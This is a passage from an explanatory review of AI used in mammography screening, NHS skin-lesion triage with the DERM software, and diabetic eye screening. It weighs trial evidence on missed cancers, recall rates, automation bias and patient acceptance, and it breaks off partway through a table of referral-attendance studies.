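A Spanish trial went further than MASAI by having no radiologist read low-risk images. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) covers 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations scored 1 to 7, about 70% of the total according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), counted as normal without human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

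The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 64%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the share of women recalled for more tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The rise in recalls exceeded the limit the researchers had set as acceptable. For every 1,000 women screened, the AI strategy recalled about seven more and found one more cancer. About one in eight recalled women has cancer under either strategy, so the extra recalls were no less likely to find cancer than the usual ones. Whether they are worth it depends on the unanswered question about overdiagnosis.

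The higher detection rate is weak evidence that clearing images without a radiologist is safe. An examination that nobody reads cannot add a detected cancer, so the whole gain must have come from the 30% that radiologists read with AI support. Clearing the other 70% could only cause cancers to be missed. The gain of one cancer per 1,000 is net of any such losses, so a programme could detect more cancers overall while sending home a few women whose cancers a radiologist would have seen.

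*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study in which researchers ran a commercial AI system on 30,724 past examinations. They estimated that if radiologists read only the examinations rated high-risk, human reading would fall by about 70% and the screening programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers it had found. In a programme that detects six cancers per 1,000 women, that is about 16 missed cancers for every 100,000 women screened. Double reading already misses many more than that, and radiologists might find more than 16 other cancers with the time saved. But the estimate is based on old images, and the present system would have found these women's cancers.

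This risk stayed hypothetical in the Spanish trial because the two strategies ran in parallel on the same women, so two radiologists working without AI also read every examination that the software cleared. The Stockholm study had a similar safeguard. AI alone did about as well as two radiologists in that study, and Fredrik Strand, its senior author, told AuntMinnie that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". His claim is bolder than Gommers's, and his study gives it some support because it compared AI alone with double reading, which MASAI did not. Neither study followed women who had received an all-clear from software alone. The Spanish researchers call for more work on the legal and safety questions before anyone leaves out the radiologist.

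### What women accept

Gatting and colleagues held 12 focus groups in November 2022 with 64 women in England aged 45 to 70, who were eligible for breast screening or soon would be. About half felt mostly positive about AI in general and seven felt mostly negative. The researchers asked the women what they thought of four ways AI might help to read mammograms.

The women's main fear was a missed cancer. Several wanted the software to be "100% accurate" before anyone used it, a standard that no human reader meets. Others allowed for some errors, and many pointed out that people make mistakes too. Their four main conditions were thorough research, a gradual introduction, double-checking of the images and continued human involvement. Many judged research by its duration, with expectations ranging from a few years to "many, many years". Some also asked about the number and diversity of the people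 in the trials.

MASAI largely meets the first condition, and EDITH is an attempt to meet the second. Double-checking is harder to provide. The women liked the idea of AI as an additional reader because more checking gave them more confidence, though one thought that going straight to AI sorting was "a bit too risky". But adding a program to two radiologists saves no reading time. Health services are interested in AI largely because it could replace one of the two, as it did in MASAI for nearly nine women in ten. A woman who hears that "AI will help the radiologist read your mammogram" may assume that the program is being added to two radiologists when it is replacing one of them.

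The women did not express concern about false positives or overdiagnosis. Gatting and colleagues also found that many believed a mammogram gives a definite answer about cancer. To women who believe this, more recalls look like extra care, and they might readily accept the rise in recalls in the Spanish trial without knowing that most women who are recalled do not have cancer. Some women will also take an AI all-clear as proof that they have no cancer.

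*Patient and Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (Hussein, Rizk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 120 people, about 90% of them women, at two British breast clinics in late 2025.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Would accept AI in their future breast care | 69% |
| Would accept AI alongside clinicians to interpret a scan | 50% |
| Would accept AI helping to decide which patients are urgent | 44.5% |
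| Would trust the AI's findings | 37% |
| More comfortable if a clinician confirmed the findings | 78% |
| More comfortable if large trials had tested the AI | 42% |

Many more respondents would accept AI than would trust its findings. Nearly twice as many wanted a clinician to confirm the results as wanted large trials, so those who would accept AI without trusting it may be relying on the clinician. However, the survey offered only general statements, and 80% of respondents knew nothing about how breast clinics might use AI. It did not ask them to choose between, for example, a more accurate program and a less accurate radiologist, so it cannot show how many missed cancers they would tolerate to keep a human reader.

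People who were comfortable with technology were much more likely to accept AI reading of scans. Among those who gave a clear answer, 56 of the 67 who were comfortable accepted it, compared with 2 of the 11 who were not. The counts in Hussein and colleagues' paper do not support their conclusion that acceptance also depended significantly on whether people had previously had breast cancer. AI reading was accepted by 15 of 22 people who had had cancer, 36 of 45 who had not, and 8 of 13 who had only had concerns. A standard test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the differences could easily be chance.

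Both studies measured whether women said they would accept AI, but breast screening gives women little opportunity to act on their views. Lund University notes that the examination feels the same whether or not software reads the image afterwards. A woman who isn't told about the software therefore can't object to it. Some participants in the English focus groups thought programmes should tell women about AI, but others saw no need, because they had never known how anyone read their mammograms.

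### Whether the radiologist catches the software's errors

Most people want a clinician to confirm the AI's findings, in breast screening as in other fields, and they assume that the clinician will notice when the AI is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, is a reason to doubt this. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions presented as an AI's. The radiologists were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez's review, published in October 2026, reports the same pattern in reading studies where the AI missed a cancer.

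Sánchez treats these findings as a warning sign rather than as settled, because they come from single or limited studies, several of them simulations. An experiment has to include many wrong suggestions to measure their effect, and the radiologists know that no patient will be harmed. In practice, radiologists may take more care over a real woman's mammogram, but they may also relax after months with a program that is nearly always right.

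MASAI provides indirect evidence from real conditions, and it seems more reassuring about false alarms than about misses. The software sent roughly one examination in nine to two readers as high-risk, yet only 1.5% of women without cancer had a false positive, the same as with standard reading. Radiologists must have judged most of those high-risk images normal, so they were evidently willing to disagree with the software when it flagged something.

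It is harder for radiologists to catch a cancer that the software overlooks than to dismiss a false mark. A mark gives them a particular spot to examine, whereas a low score with no marks gives them nothing specific to check, and they know that very few such images contain a cancer. If low scores had made radiologists much less careful, interval cancers should have risen in the AI group, but they did not. So automation bias, if it occurred, did not outweigh the software's benefits. But the overall rates do not show how often radiologists found cancers in images that the software had scored as low-risk, and that figure is needed to judge whether their review of those images adds much.

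Warning doctors about the problem does not seem to be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. A newer idea is for the software to flag when it may be unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that researchers including Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital presented at a radiology conference that ended on 3 December 2026. The system sorts the AI's predictions into positive ones the radiologist can rely on, negative ones she can rely on, and a third group for which it advises her to use her own judgement.

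Radiologists detected 61.7% of cancers without help, 73.3% with standard AI, and 93% or 95% with the three zones (Hall gives both figures). Specificity did not differ significantly. These gains are striking, but the test images were very unlike those in a screening programme. A third of the images that unaided radiologists cleared contained cancer, so cancer must have been extremely common in the set. In real screening, well over 99% of cleared women are free of it. Higher sensitivity also does not prove that automation bias fell. To show that, the researchers would need to compare how radiologists did on the cases that the AI got wrong. Bahl says that the method needs larger studies and more varied screening populations.

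Programmes can also protect radiologists' judgement by having them read each image without seeing the AI's result, as in the Stockholm study. When the software's score passed a set threshold, the case went to the consensus conference even if no radiologist had flagged it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists who have not seen the score cannot defer to it, so their reading remains an independent second opinion. The same arrangement works with one radiologist and one program, which would keep much of the saving in staff time. However, radiologists would read without the software's marks, which help them find subtle cancers, and those at the conference could still wrongly dismiss a cancer that only the software had found. For catching cancers the software misses, though, this arrangement is better than showing radiologists a reassuring score and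 asking whether they agree.

Any such check depends on radiologists remaining good at reading without help, and regular use of AI may erode that skill. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards, though other changes over that time may explain the drop. Breast screening programmes could look for the same decline by having radiologists regularly read some images without the software, and by recording how many cancers they find in images the software scored as low-risk.

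## Skin cancer checks in England: AI that can discharge a patient

In the Spanish breast trial, radiologists still read every image that the software cleared. Some English hospitals have dropped that safeguard for suspected skin cancer. They use DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, which classifies photographs of moles and other marks on the skin. If it classifies all of a patient's lesions as harmless, the hospital can discharge the patient without a dermatologist's review. DERM's all-clear is therefore autonomous, but it sorts referrals rather than screening healthy people, because these patients have already noticed something and seen a doctor about it.

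### From the GP to the discharge letter

GPs refer anyone with a suspicious lesion to an urgent pathway that should diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that GPs referred over 650,000 people this way in 2023/24, and that 120,000 people did not get an answer in time. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), an assessment of DERM by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on tests and treatments.

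At an imaging clinic, a healthcare assistant, nurse or photographer takes pictures with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM puts each lesion into one of seven categories. Six are for cancers, pre-cancers or abnormal moles, and the seventh is for benign lesions. If a lesion could belong to more than one category, the software reports the most serious. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for DERM, for example because hair covers them or because they are on the palms, soles or nails.

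A patient whose lesions are all classed as benign gets a letter and is discharged, according to *Teledermatology Rapid Access Clinic*, a patient leaflet from Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust. "In all other cases" a dermatologist reviews the images and medical history and decides what to do. NHS England says discharged patients are also advised to keep watching the lesion and to seek help if it changes.

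Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London began letting AI discharge patients without a dermatologist's check in December 2024, according to the conference abstract *Deploying AI for skin cancer in NHS*. Its sister hospital followed in July 2025, as the trust announced in *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology* (2025). All 18 trusts in the South East of England are adopting the DERM software from autumn 2026, extending it to another 9 million people, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*. Another 25 trusts already use the software, but not all have let it discharge patients alone. NHS England suggests that new sites begin by having a clinician check each all-clear, and drop this "second read" once they are confident. Some of the 18 trusts may therefore start with a dermatologist checking the all-clears.

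### How often the software misses a cancer

In data that Skin Analytics collected from hospitals between 2020 and 2023, DERM had a sensitivity of 97% for skin cancer and 95% for melanoma, the deadliest kind. The data covered 85,955 lesions, but NICE notes that only 27,747 had outcomes that could be used to calculate sensitivity. In draft guidance, NICE warned that on these figures the software could misdiagnose one melanoma in 20 and wrongly discharge the patient.

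Dermatologists miss cancers too, and three studies allow a comparison. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) compared DERM with teledermatology, in which a dermatologist assesses photographs remotely. An earlier study led by Marsden compared DERM with face-to-face examination. Some of the researchers work for Skin Analytics. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) studied the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at the researchers' own hospital department in Salford, from November 2024, and compared its results with biopsy results.

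| Comparison | DERM sensitivity | Dermatologists' sensitivity | DERM specificity | Dermatologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teledermatology (2024) | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Face-to-face examination (2023) | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |
| Salford, mostly biopsied lesions seen face to face (2026) | 95.3% | 88.5% | 21% | 61% |

The differences in sensitivity in the two Marsden studies could be due to chance, and neither study tested whether DERM and dermatologists were equivalent. The Salford figures understate the accuracy of both DERM and the dermatologists because they cover only lesions suspicious enough to biopsy, which excludes most of the easy benign cases. They also count only the dermatologist's first-listed diagnosis, even though the dermatologist had ordered a biopsy and so had not dismissed the lesion.

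Stanciuc reports that Skin Analytics now says DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out. The second figure is high partly because few of the patients checked have cancer. Suppose 1,000 suitable patients include 60 with cancer, and the software clears 350 people. With 97% sensitivity, it would miss about two cancers, so 348 of the 350 all-clears would be correct, which is over 99%. But clearing 350 people at random would still be right 94% of the time.

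The same caution applies to the 99.96% figure for ruling out melanoma that the Chelsea and Westminster trust gives in *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital leads the way with autonomous AI technology*. Melanoma is rare even among urgent referrals, so a mediocre test would also score highly. It is more useful to compare the AI with dermatologists on how often they are right when they rule melanoma out. Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), written for NHS England, made that comparison, and Stanciuc gives the results as 98.9% for dermatologists seeing patients face to face and 99.8% for DERM. This is encouraging, though the dermatologists' figure pools separate studies of other patients.

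### What a dermatologist's check adds

In Salford, dermatologists reviewed every discharge the software proposed. Of 311 such lesions, they agreed to discharge 231 and called the patients in for the other 80. Biopsies found four cancers among the 80: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas, a slow-growing type that rarely spreads. The software was therefore wrong about at least 4 of the 311 lesions, or about 1 in 78. Nobody biopsied the 231 discharged lesions, so any cancers among them are not counted.

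Those four cancers were found in 80 extra appointments, a rate of 5%, which is almost the same as the 6% found among urgent referrals generally. If a 6% chance of cancer justifies an urgent appointment, these patients deserved one too. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, but Earnshaw and colleagues have reason to call the removal of human review potentially premature.

Much of the reduction in appointments also comes from removing the dermatologist's second read. In a pilot at Chelsea and Westminster, 21% of patients went home after DERM and a remote dermatologist both judged their lesions benign. Skin Analytics expected this to rise to as much as 38% without the dermatologist. NICE cites data from two trusts where the second reader overturned 40% to 50% of proposed discharges. Autonomous use therefore avoids many appointments for patients whom a dermatologist would have wanted to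 see.

The net gain is smaller than the headline figures suggest, because dermatologists who review photographs also discharge patients. Skin Analytics' *Autonomous AI* projects from pilot numbers that teledermatology alone would discharge 37% of patients. With autonomous DERM, the total would be 54%, with the software discharging 36% and the trust's dermatologists 18%. NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of cases.

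### Darker skin

There is little evidence on patients with black or brown skin. None of the participants in the 2023 Marsden study had black skin, and 1% did in the 2024 study. Skin Analytics' more recent data show no missed cancers in these patients, but NICE considers the numbers too small to rely on, because people from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK.

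NICE therefore requires a clinician to review the results of patients with black or brown skin. This affects about 2% to 4% of patients, according to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*. The company also told NICE that clinicians are less accurate on darker skin. If so, the review protects these patients less than it would protect others, though the AI and a clinician together should still miss fewer cancers than either would alone.

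### Trusting an all-clear and trusting a referral

When DERM flags a lesion, its referral is only a suggestion. A dermatologist looks at the images and the patient's history and makes the decision, and a biopsy can settle the diagnosis. DERM's specific label is often wrong. In Salford it matched the biopsy for 28.6% of lesions, compared with 61.6% for the dermatologists. This is partly deliberate, since reporting the most serious possibility makes a missed cancer less likely. A wrong flag can cause worry and an unnecessary biopsy, and automation bias may lead a dermatologist to take the label too seriously.

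An all-clear is in practice a decision, because it ends the urgent investigation. If it is wrong, the error comes to light only if the patient notices a change and goes back. The Danish psychologists who tried a mental health model would let it pass patients on to an interview but not turn anyone away, whereas DERM can discharge patients but cannot send anyone for treatment. Hospitals have a practical reason to let DERM discharge patients, because only discharges free up appointments.

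The evidence is weakest for discharged patients, who depend on it most, because hospitals biopsy many of the lesions that the software flags but very few that it clears. Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, reported that DERM had assessed 1,150 confirmed cancers at two trusts, and that no discharged patient had come back with cancer in the same lesion. That is reassuring only if patients with missed cancers had time to notice them and returned to the same service. After Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) criticised the study in a commentary, the researchers conceded in their *Response* that the point about attrition bias, the distortion caused by missing follow-up, was partly correct, but maintained that it did not substantially undermine their results.

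Patients who receive the letter have to trust the result enough to go home, but not so much that they ignore a mole that keeps growing. NICE's lay committee members worried that people cleared by AI alone might not believe the result and would return to their GP. Either reaction is a problem, and a survey asking whether people "trust AI" would not distinguish between them.

### What NICE allowed

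NICE's draft guidance of August 2024, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the health service used DERM. After formal challenges, a panel found that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, which allows a promising product to be used while evidence accumulates. The final guidance of May 2025 allows hospitals to use DERM for three years, provided the software has the relevant regulatory approvals and Skin Analytics shows that it is collecting evidence. Hospitals must monitor DERM's performance and, where necessary, add human review or other safeguards beyond the review for darker skin.

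NICE wanted to know how accurate DERM is compared with teledermatology, particularly on darker skin, and whether it frees dermatologists' time. In March 2026 NICE moved the general accuracy comparison from "essential" evidence to evidence that would only support a decision. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) describes the existing evidence for this comparison as "good indirect evidence". Evidence on accuracy on darker skin and the effect on services is still essential. DERM could therefore be adopted routinely without a new study directly comparing how many cancers it and remote dermatologists miss, which seems a weak basis for removing the dermatologist.

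### What patients said

Little published evidence comes from people who used the service. An evaluation cited by NICE included interviews with 21 patients who had been offered a DERM assessment at four sites. They were highly satisfied, mainly because it was quick, and some said a clinician's review was important for them to accept AI. That review reassured the 18 staff interviewed, though they would accept its eventual removal, so a dermatologist probably reviewed at least some of these patients' results. The patients' satisfaction is therefore not evidence that they would trust an all-clear from software alone.

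NICE gives no count of patients who asked for a human review or declined the software. NHS England recommends informed consent before DERM analyses anyone's images, so hospitals could record refusals. However, NICE's evidence plan does not list refusals among the data to be collected, and the three-year trial period could end without a count.

Other findings concern hypothetical services, even when the respondents were patients. In *Patient perspectives of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Kawsar and colleagues (2023) surveyed people whose lesions DERM had analysed at Chelsea and Westminster. Neither the patients nor their dermatologists saw DERM's result, so no patient had to decide whether to believe an all-clear.

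In a larger experiment, over 2,300 patients, members of the public and GPs chose between imaginary AI tools that differed in accuracy, cost and other features. All three groups cared most about avoiding missed cancers, GPs especially, according to the University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026). Participants preferred tools that clinicians use in a GP surgery to tools that patients use alone at home. DERM falls between the two, since patients meet a GP and a photographer but may never meet anyone who interprets the image.

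### What dermatologists objected to

The British Association of Dermatologists criticised DERM in letters in 2022 and 2023, when Skin Analytics' own dermatologists were offering second reads. One objection was that these doctors should belong to each hospital's multidisciplinary cancer team. The company's *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023) argued that the guidance behind this claim was 17 years old, was not mandatory and did not clearly require such membership. Autonomous use has since removed the second reader. In *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK's most common cancer* (2025), the association supported adopting suitable AI but asked for stronger regulation, better data and training.

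Clinical experts told NICE that ruling out cancer is only part of a dermatologist's job. DERM recognises a limited number of harmless conditions, so a patient with an inflammatory skin disease may leave the urgent pathway without a diagnosis or treatment and join a slower queue. A face-to-face appointment also lets the doctor check the rest of the skin for lesions that nobody photographed, though the experts conceded that full-body checks were not practical with current staffing.

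Skin Analytics' strongest reply is that delay also harms people. It told NICE that GPs wrongly send a third of high-risk skin cancers to routine lists, where patients may wait up to a year. NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* records that the committee accepted there was an unmet need. According to Stanciuc, the company estimates that DERM will free 13,500 consultant hours a year in the South East. That time could allow earlier treatment of more cancers than DERM misses, but only if dermatologists spend it on patients from the routine lists and the patients DERM discharges do not refill those lists.

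## Diabetic eye screening: results given without an eye doctor

Patients assessed by DERM learn the outcome later, from a letter or a dermatologist. In diabetic eye screening, software can produce a result while the patient is still in the clinic, and the nurse or assistant who passes it on usually cannot check it. American clinics have been able to use such software since 2018, so there is evidence of how patients act on a result from software alone, as well as what they say about it.

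Diabetes can make blood vessels in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, leak or become blocked. The resulting damage is called diabetic retinopathy, and it is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Most people notice nothing until the disease is severe, but treatment works best before then.

Regular eye checks can prevent a lot of blindness. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that England's national programme, which began in 2003 and uses human graders, had 83% uptake in 2017–18. By 2010, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certifiable blindness among working-age adults there, for the first time in at least five decades. Attendance is lower in many other countries. *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36% of patients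 with type 2 diabetes in Denmark missed their recommended check in 2023. Fewer than two-thirds of American adults with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule. About 80% of people with diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries, which often lack systematic screening and have few specialists.

### From photograph to result

LumineticsCore, the first of these systems to reach American clinics, needs two photographs of each retina. Clinic staff take them, often after only a few hours of training. One algorithm checks within seconds that the photographs are sharp and properly exposed, and that they show the right part of the eye. If they fail the check, the operator tries again, and after repeated failures the software recommends drops to widen the pupils. A second algorithm looks for bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and combines these signs into a single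 result.

A positive result means that the patient has swelling at the centre of the retina or retinopathy that is worse than mild, and should see an eye doctor. A patient with a negative result should be tested again in 12 months, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*. Mild retinopathy counts as negative, so a negative result does not mean that the eyes are perfectly healthy. If good enough photographs cannot be taken, the patient gets no result.

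Researchers disagree about whether to call this a diagnosis. The productivity trial's report says the system alone makes the medical diagnosis, while a 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, says it identifies people who need referral but does not give a final diagnosis. In practice, as with DERM, patients with a positive result are referred, and a negative result is a decision not to refer. But eye patients have a date for their next test, which gives the clinic a second chance to find a disease that usually develops slowly.

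### The trial behind the 2018 authorisation

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system, then called IDx-DR. It was the first diagnostic software the agency had authorised to work without a clinician's interpretation. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) provided the main evidence. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin judged each case from better photographs than the system used, covering more than twice as much of the retina, and from a scan of retinal thickness.

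Of the 819 people with usable results from both the software and the expert graders, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. The trial deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients. After statistical adjustment, partly to account for this, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. Another 40 people had no complete expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

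The software missed about one case in eight, but few of the most dangerous ones. It flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading standard. Those studies had different patients, and Abràmoff headed the company behind the system, so the comparison is weaker than a trial that tested both methods on the same eyes. It still suggests that a routine visit to an eye doctor is less reliable than most patients would assume.

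An eye doctor, however, can also notice other diseases. In the trial, the software gave a negative result to 6 of 11 people with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and to 13 of 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. The software tests only for diabetic eye disease, so these results were not errors. But a patient who thinks a negative result means her eyes are healthy might skip an examination that would have found another disease.

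In the IDx-DR trial, 73% of the people flagged had the disease, but the disease was far more common among participants than it is in many clinics. Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, tested a different system on 193 Australian patients, only two of whom needed referral. Its specificity was about 92%, similar to that of IDx-DR, but with so few patients needing referral, 15 of its 17 positive results were false alarms.

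### Current systems and how much clinics use them

Three systems now have FDA clearance: LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. The newest, AEYE-DS, needs one photograph per eye and works with a handheld camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports that AEYE-DS had 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity in its first trial. About 12% of participants had the disease, and 60% of positive results were correct. About 88% of participants did not need eye drops. Most of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

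Independent comparisons on the same images have found large differences between these products. Retinal Physician describes an American study of seven systems, using images from nearly 24,000 veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. The researchers did not name the systems, so a clinic could not use the study to choose one. A later English study named the eight systems it tested on about 200,000 screening visits. Sensitivity for disease that needs referral ranged from 84% to 99%. Among people with no visible retinopathy, the best system wrongly flagged 4% and the worst 61%. Each system's accuracy was similar across ethnic groups. With differences this large between products, a general question about whether someone trusts AI to check their eyes is hard to answer sensibly.

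Under the service envisaged in the English study, human graders would examine every case the software flagged and a sample of those it cleared, so patients would wait for a human decision on any positive result. Scotland has used software to sort images since 2011, but few other national or regional programmes have adopted it widely, according to Retinal Physician.

The fully autonomous systems seem to have spread slowly in the United States. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say that the two older ones account for less than 0.1% of American screenings, even though insurers pay for the test. The maker of LumineticsCore reports that over 1,000 clinics have it. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues' figures imply that fewer than 20 million Americans with diabetes have an eye check each year, so 0.1% would be fewer than 20,000 tests, or under 20 a year for each of those clinics. Both the 0.1% and the clinic count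 come from companies with an interest in the answer. Either one of these figures is wrong or out of date, or many clinics hardly use the software.

Poor photographs may be one reason for low use. In the 2018 trial, the software could produce a result for 96% of participants. In an American study reported by MDedge, 42.5% of photographs from primary care clinics were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialty clinics had a trained photographer, so clinics that use the software may need one too.

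### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses there photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Nurses in the study *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) said that results for normal-looking images usually came back within one or two weeks. Google's software identified retinopathy with over 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes. The company's researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months to watch nurses use it.

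The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject lower-quality images, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some wasted time trying to retake or edit it.

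The internet connection caused more delay. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in its first two hours.

Laboratory accuracy figures cover only the images that the software can grade. Suppose that 100 people with retinopathy come to a clinic, and that the software has 90% sensitivity but rejects the photographs of 20 of them. It flags 72 of the remaining 80 and misses eight. The other 20 need to travel to another clinic for a diagnosis. If half of them cannot, 10 people go undiagnosed because of rejected photographs, more than the eight the software missed. A clinic also cannot assume that people with poor photographs are healthy. In the IDx-DR trial, 10 of the 33 people whose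 images the software could not grade had more than mild retinopathy, a slightly higher share than among everyone else.

Refusing a blurred image is safer than guessing, so simply making the software less strict would have added risk. Google instead changed the study's procedure so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images and the patient's records before deciding whether a trip was necessary, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. This cut unnecessary travel, but it again relied on the specialists whose shortage had been the reason for using AI.

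*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later Thai study, found that the software had a sensitivity of 91% for sight-threatening disease, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who checked its work, and about the same specificity. In ordinary clinics, it was as accurate as its developers had hoped on the images it could assess, but it still rejected between 8% and 39% of images, according to Retinal Physician.

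Beede told MIT Technology Review that patients did not much mind whether an AI or a person read their images: "They cared more about what their experience was going to be." This is Beede's impression, since the published study was based on interviews with nurses. Two randomised trials give better evidence of how patients respond.

### What patients did with the result

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the ACCESS trial, which randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. One group had an immediate AI exam at their diabetes clinic. The other got a referral to an eye doctor and a scripted explanation of why eye exams matter.

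| | AI exam at the clinic | Referral to an eye doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 81 | 82 |
| Had an eye exam within six months | 81 (100%) | 18 (22%) |
| Flagged by the software | 25 | Not applicable |
| Saw an eye doctor as advised | 16 of 25 (64%) | 18 of 82 (22%) |

The large difference in exam completion follows almost directly from the study's design. Young people in the AI group were already at the clinic and had agreed to take part, so they only had to sit in front of a camera, while those in the other group had to arrange and get to another appointment. Acceptance was high, since only six of the 170 eligible candidates declined to join, but some candidates had been in an earlier study of the same software and may have been unusually willing.

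The follow-through figures compare people in different situations. The 64% rate is for people who had just heard that something might be wrong with their eyes, while the 22% rate is for people who had a routine referral and no result. About the same number of people in each group saw an eye doctor as advised, but the software changed which people went. Judged against a retina specialist's review of the AI group's images, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about 10 of the 25 people it flagged had the disease. None of the 18 people in the other group who saw an eye doctor had it.

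These figures also imply that about 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms. Seeing an eye doctor was still sensible at those odds, but a patient can do so without believing the result, or even while hoping the doctor will overturn it. Follow-through therefore shows whether patients treat the software's result as a reason for another test, but it is weak evidence of whether they accept it as a diagnosis.

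The Rwandan trial, RAIDERS, was a closer comparison because everyone in it had a positive AI result. In 2021 four clinics used AI to screen 827 people with diabetes, and researchers randomised the 275 whom it flagged. One group got the AI's result immediately, in a colour-coded report. The other waited three to five days for a human grader's result, which came by text message and phone. In the first group, 51.5% attended a referral visit within 30 days of learning that they needed one, compared with 39.6% in the second. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). Patients who got the immediate result also came sooner, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review.

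RAIDERS came closer than the other studies to isolating the effect of timing, but its groups also differed in whether a machine or a person graded the images, and in whether patients heard in person or by phone. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) says that the trial isolated timing, but it cannot separate timing from these other differences. If patients trusted human graders more, that would have favoured the delayed result and reduced the 12-point gain from the immediate one. If they preferred AI, some of the gain might have come from that preference. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes a trial designed for 2,364 people that also compares an immediate AI result with a later human one by phone. Its main outcome counts only patients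 who truly have referable disease, so false alarms will not inflate the attendance figures, but this trial will not separate the effect of speed from that of who graded the images either.

Leigh and colleagues pooled six studies and found that people were nearly twice as likely to attend a referral after AI screening. Results varied widely between studies, and in most of the studies the AI group had other advantages.

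| Study | Attended after AI screening | Attended in the comparison group | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ACCESS | 64% | 22% | Comparison group had no result |
| United States, adults | 55% | 19% | Comparison group had no result and came from earlier records; AI group got calls to arrange the visit |
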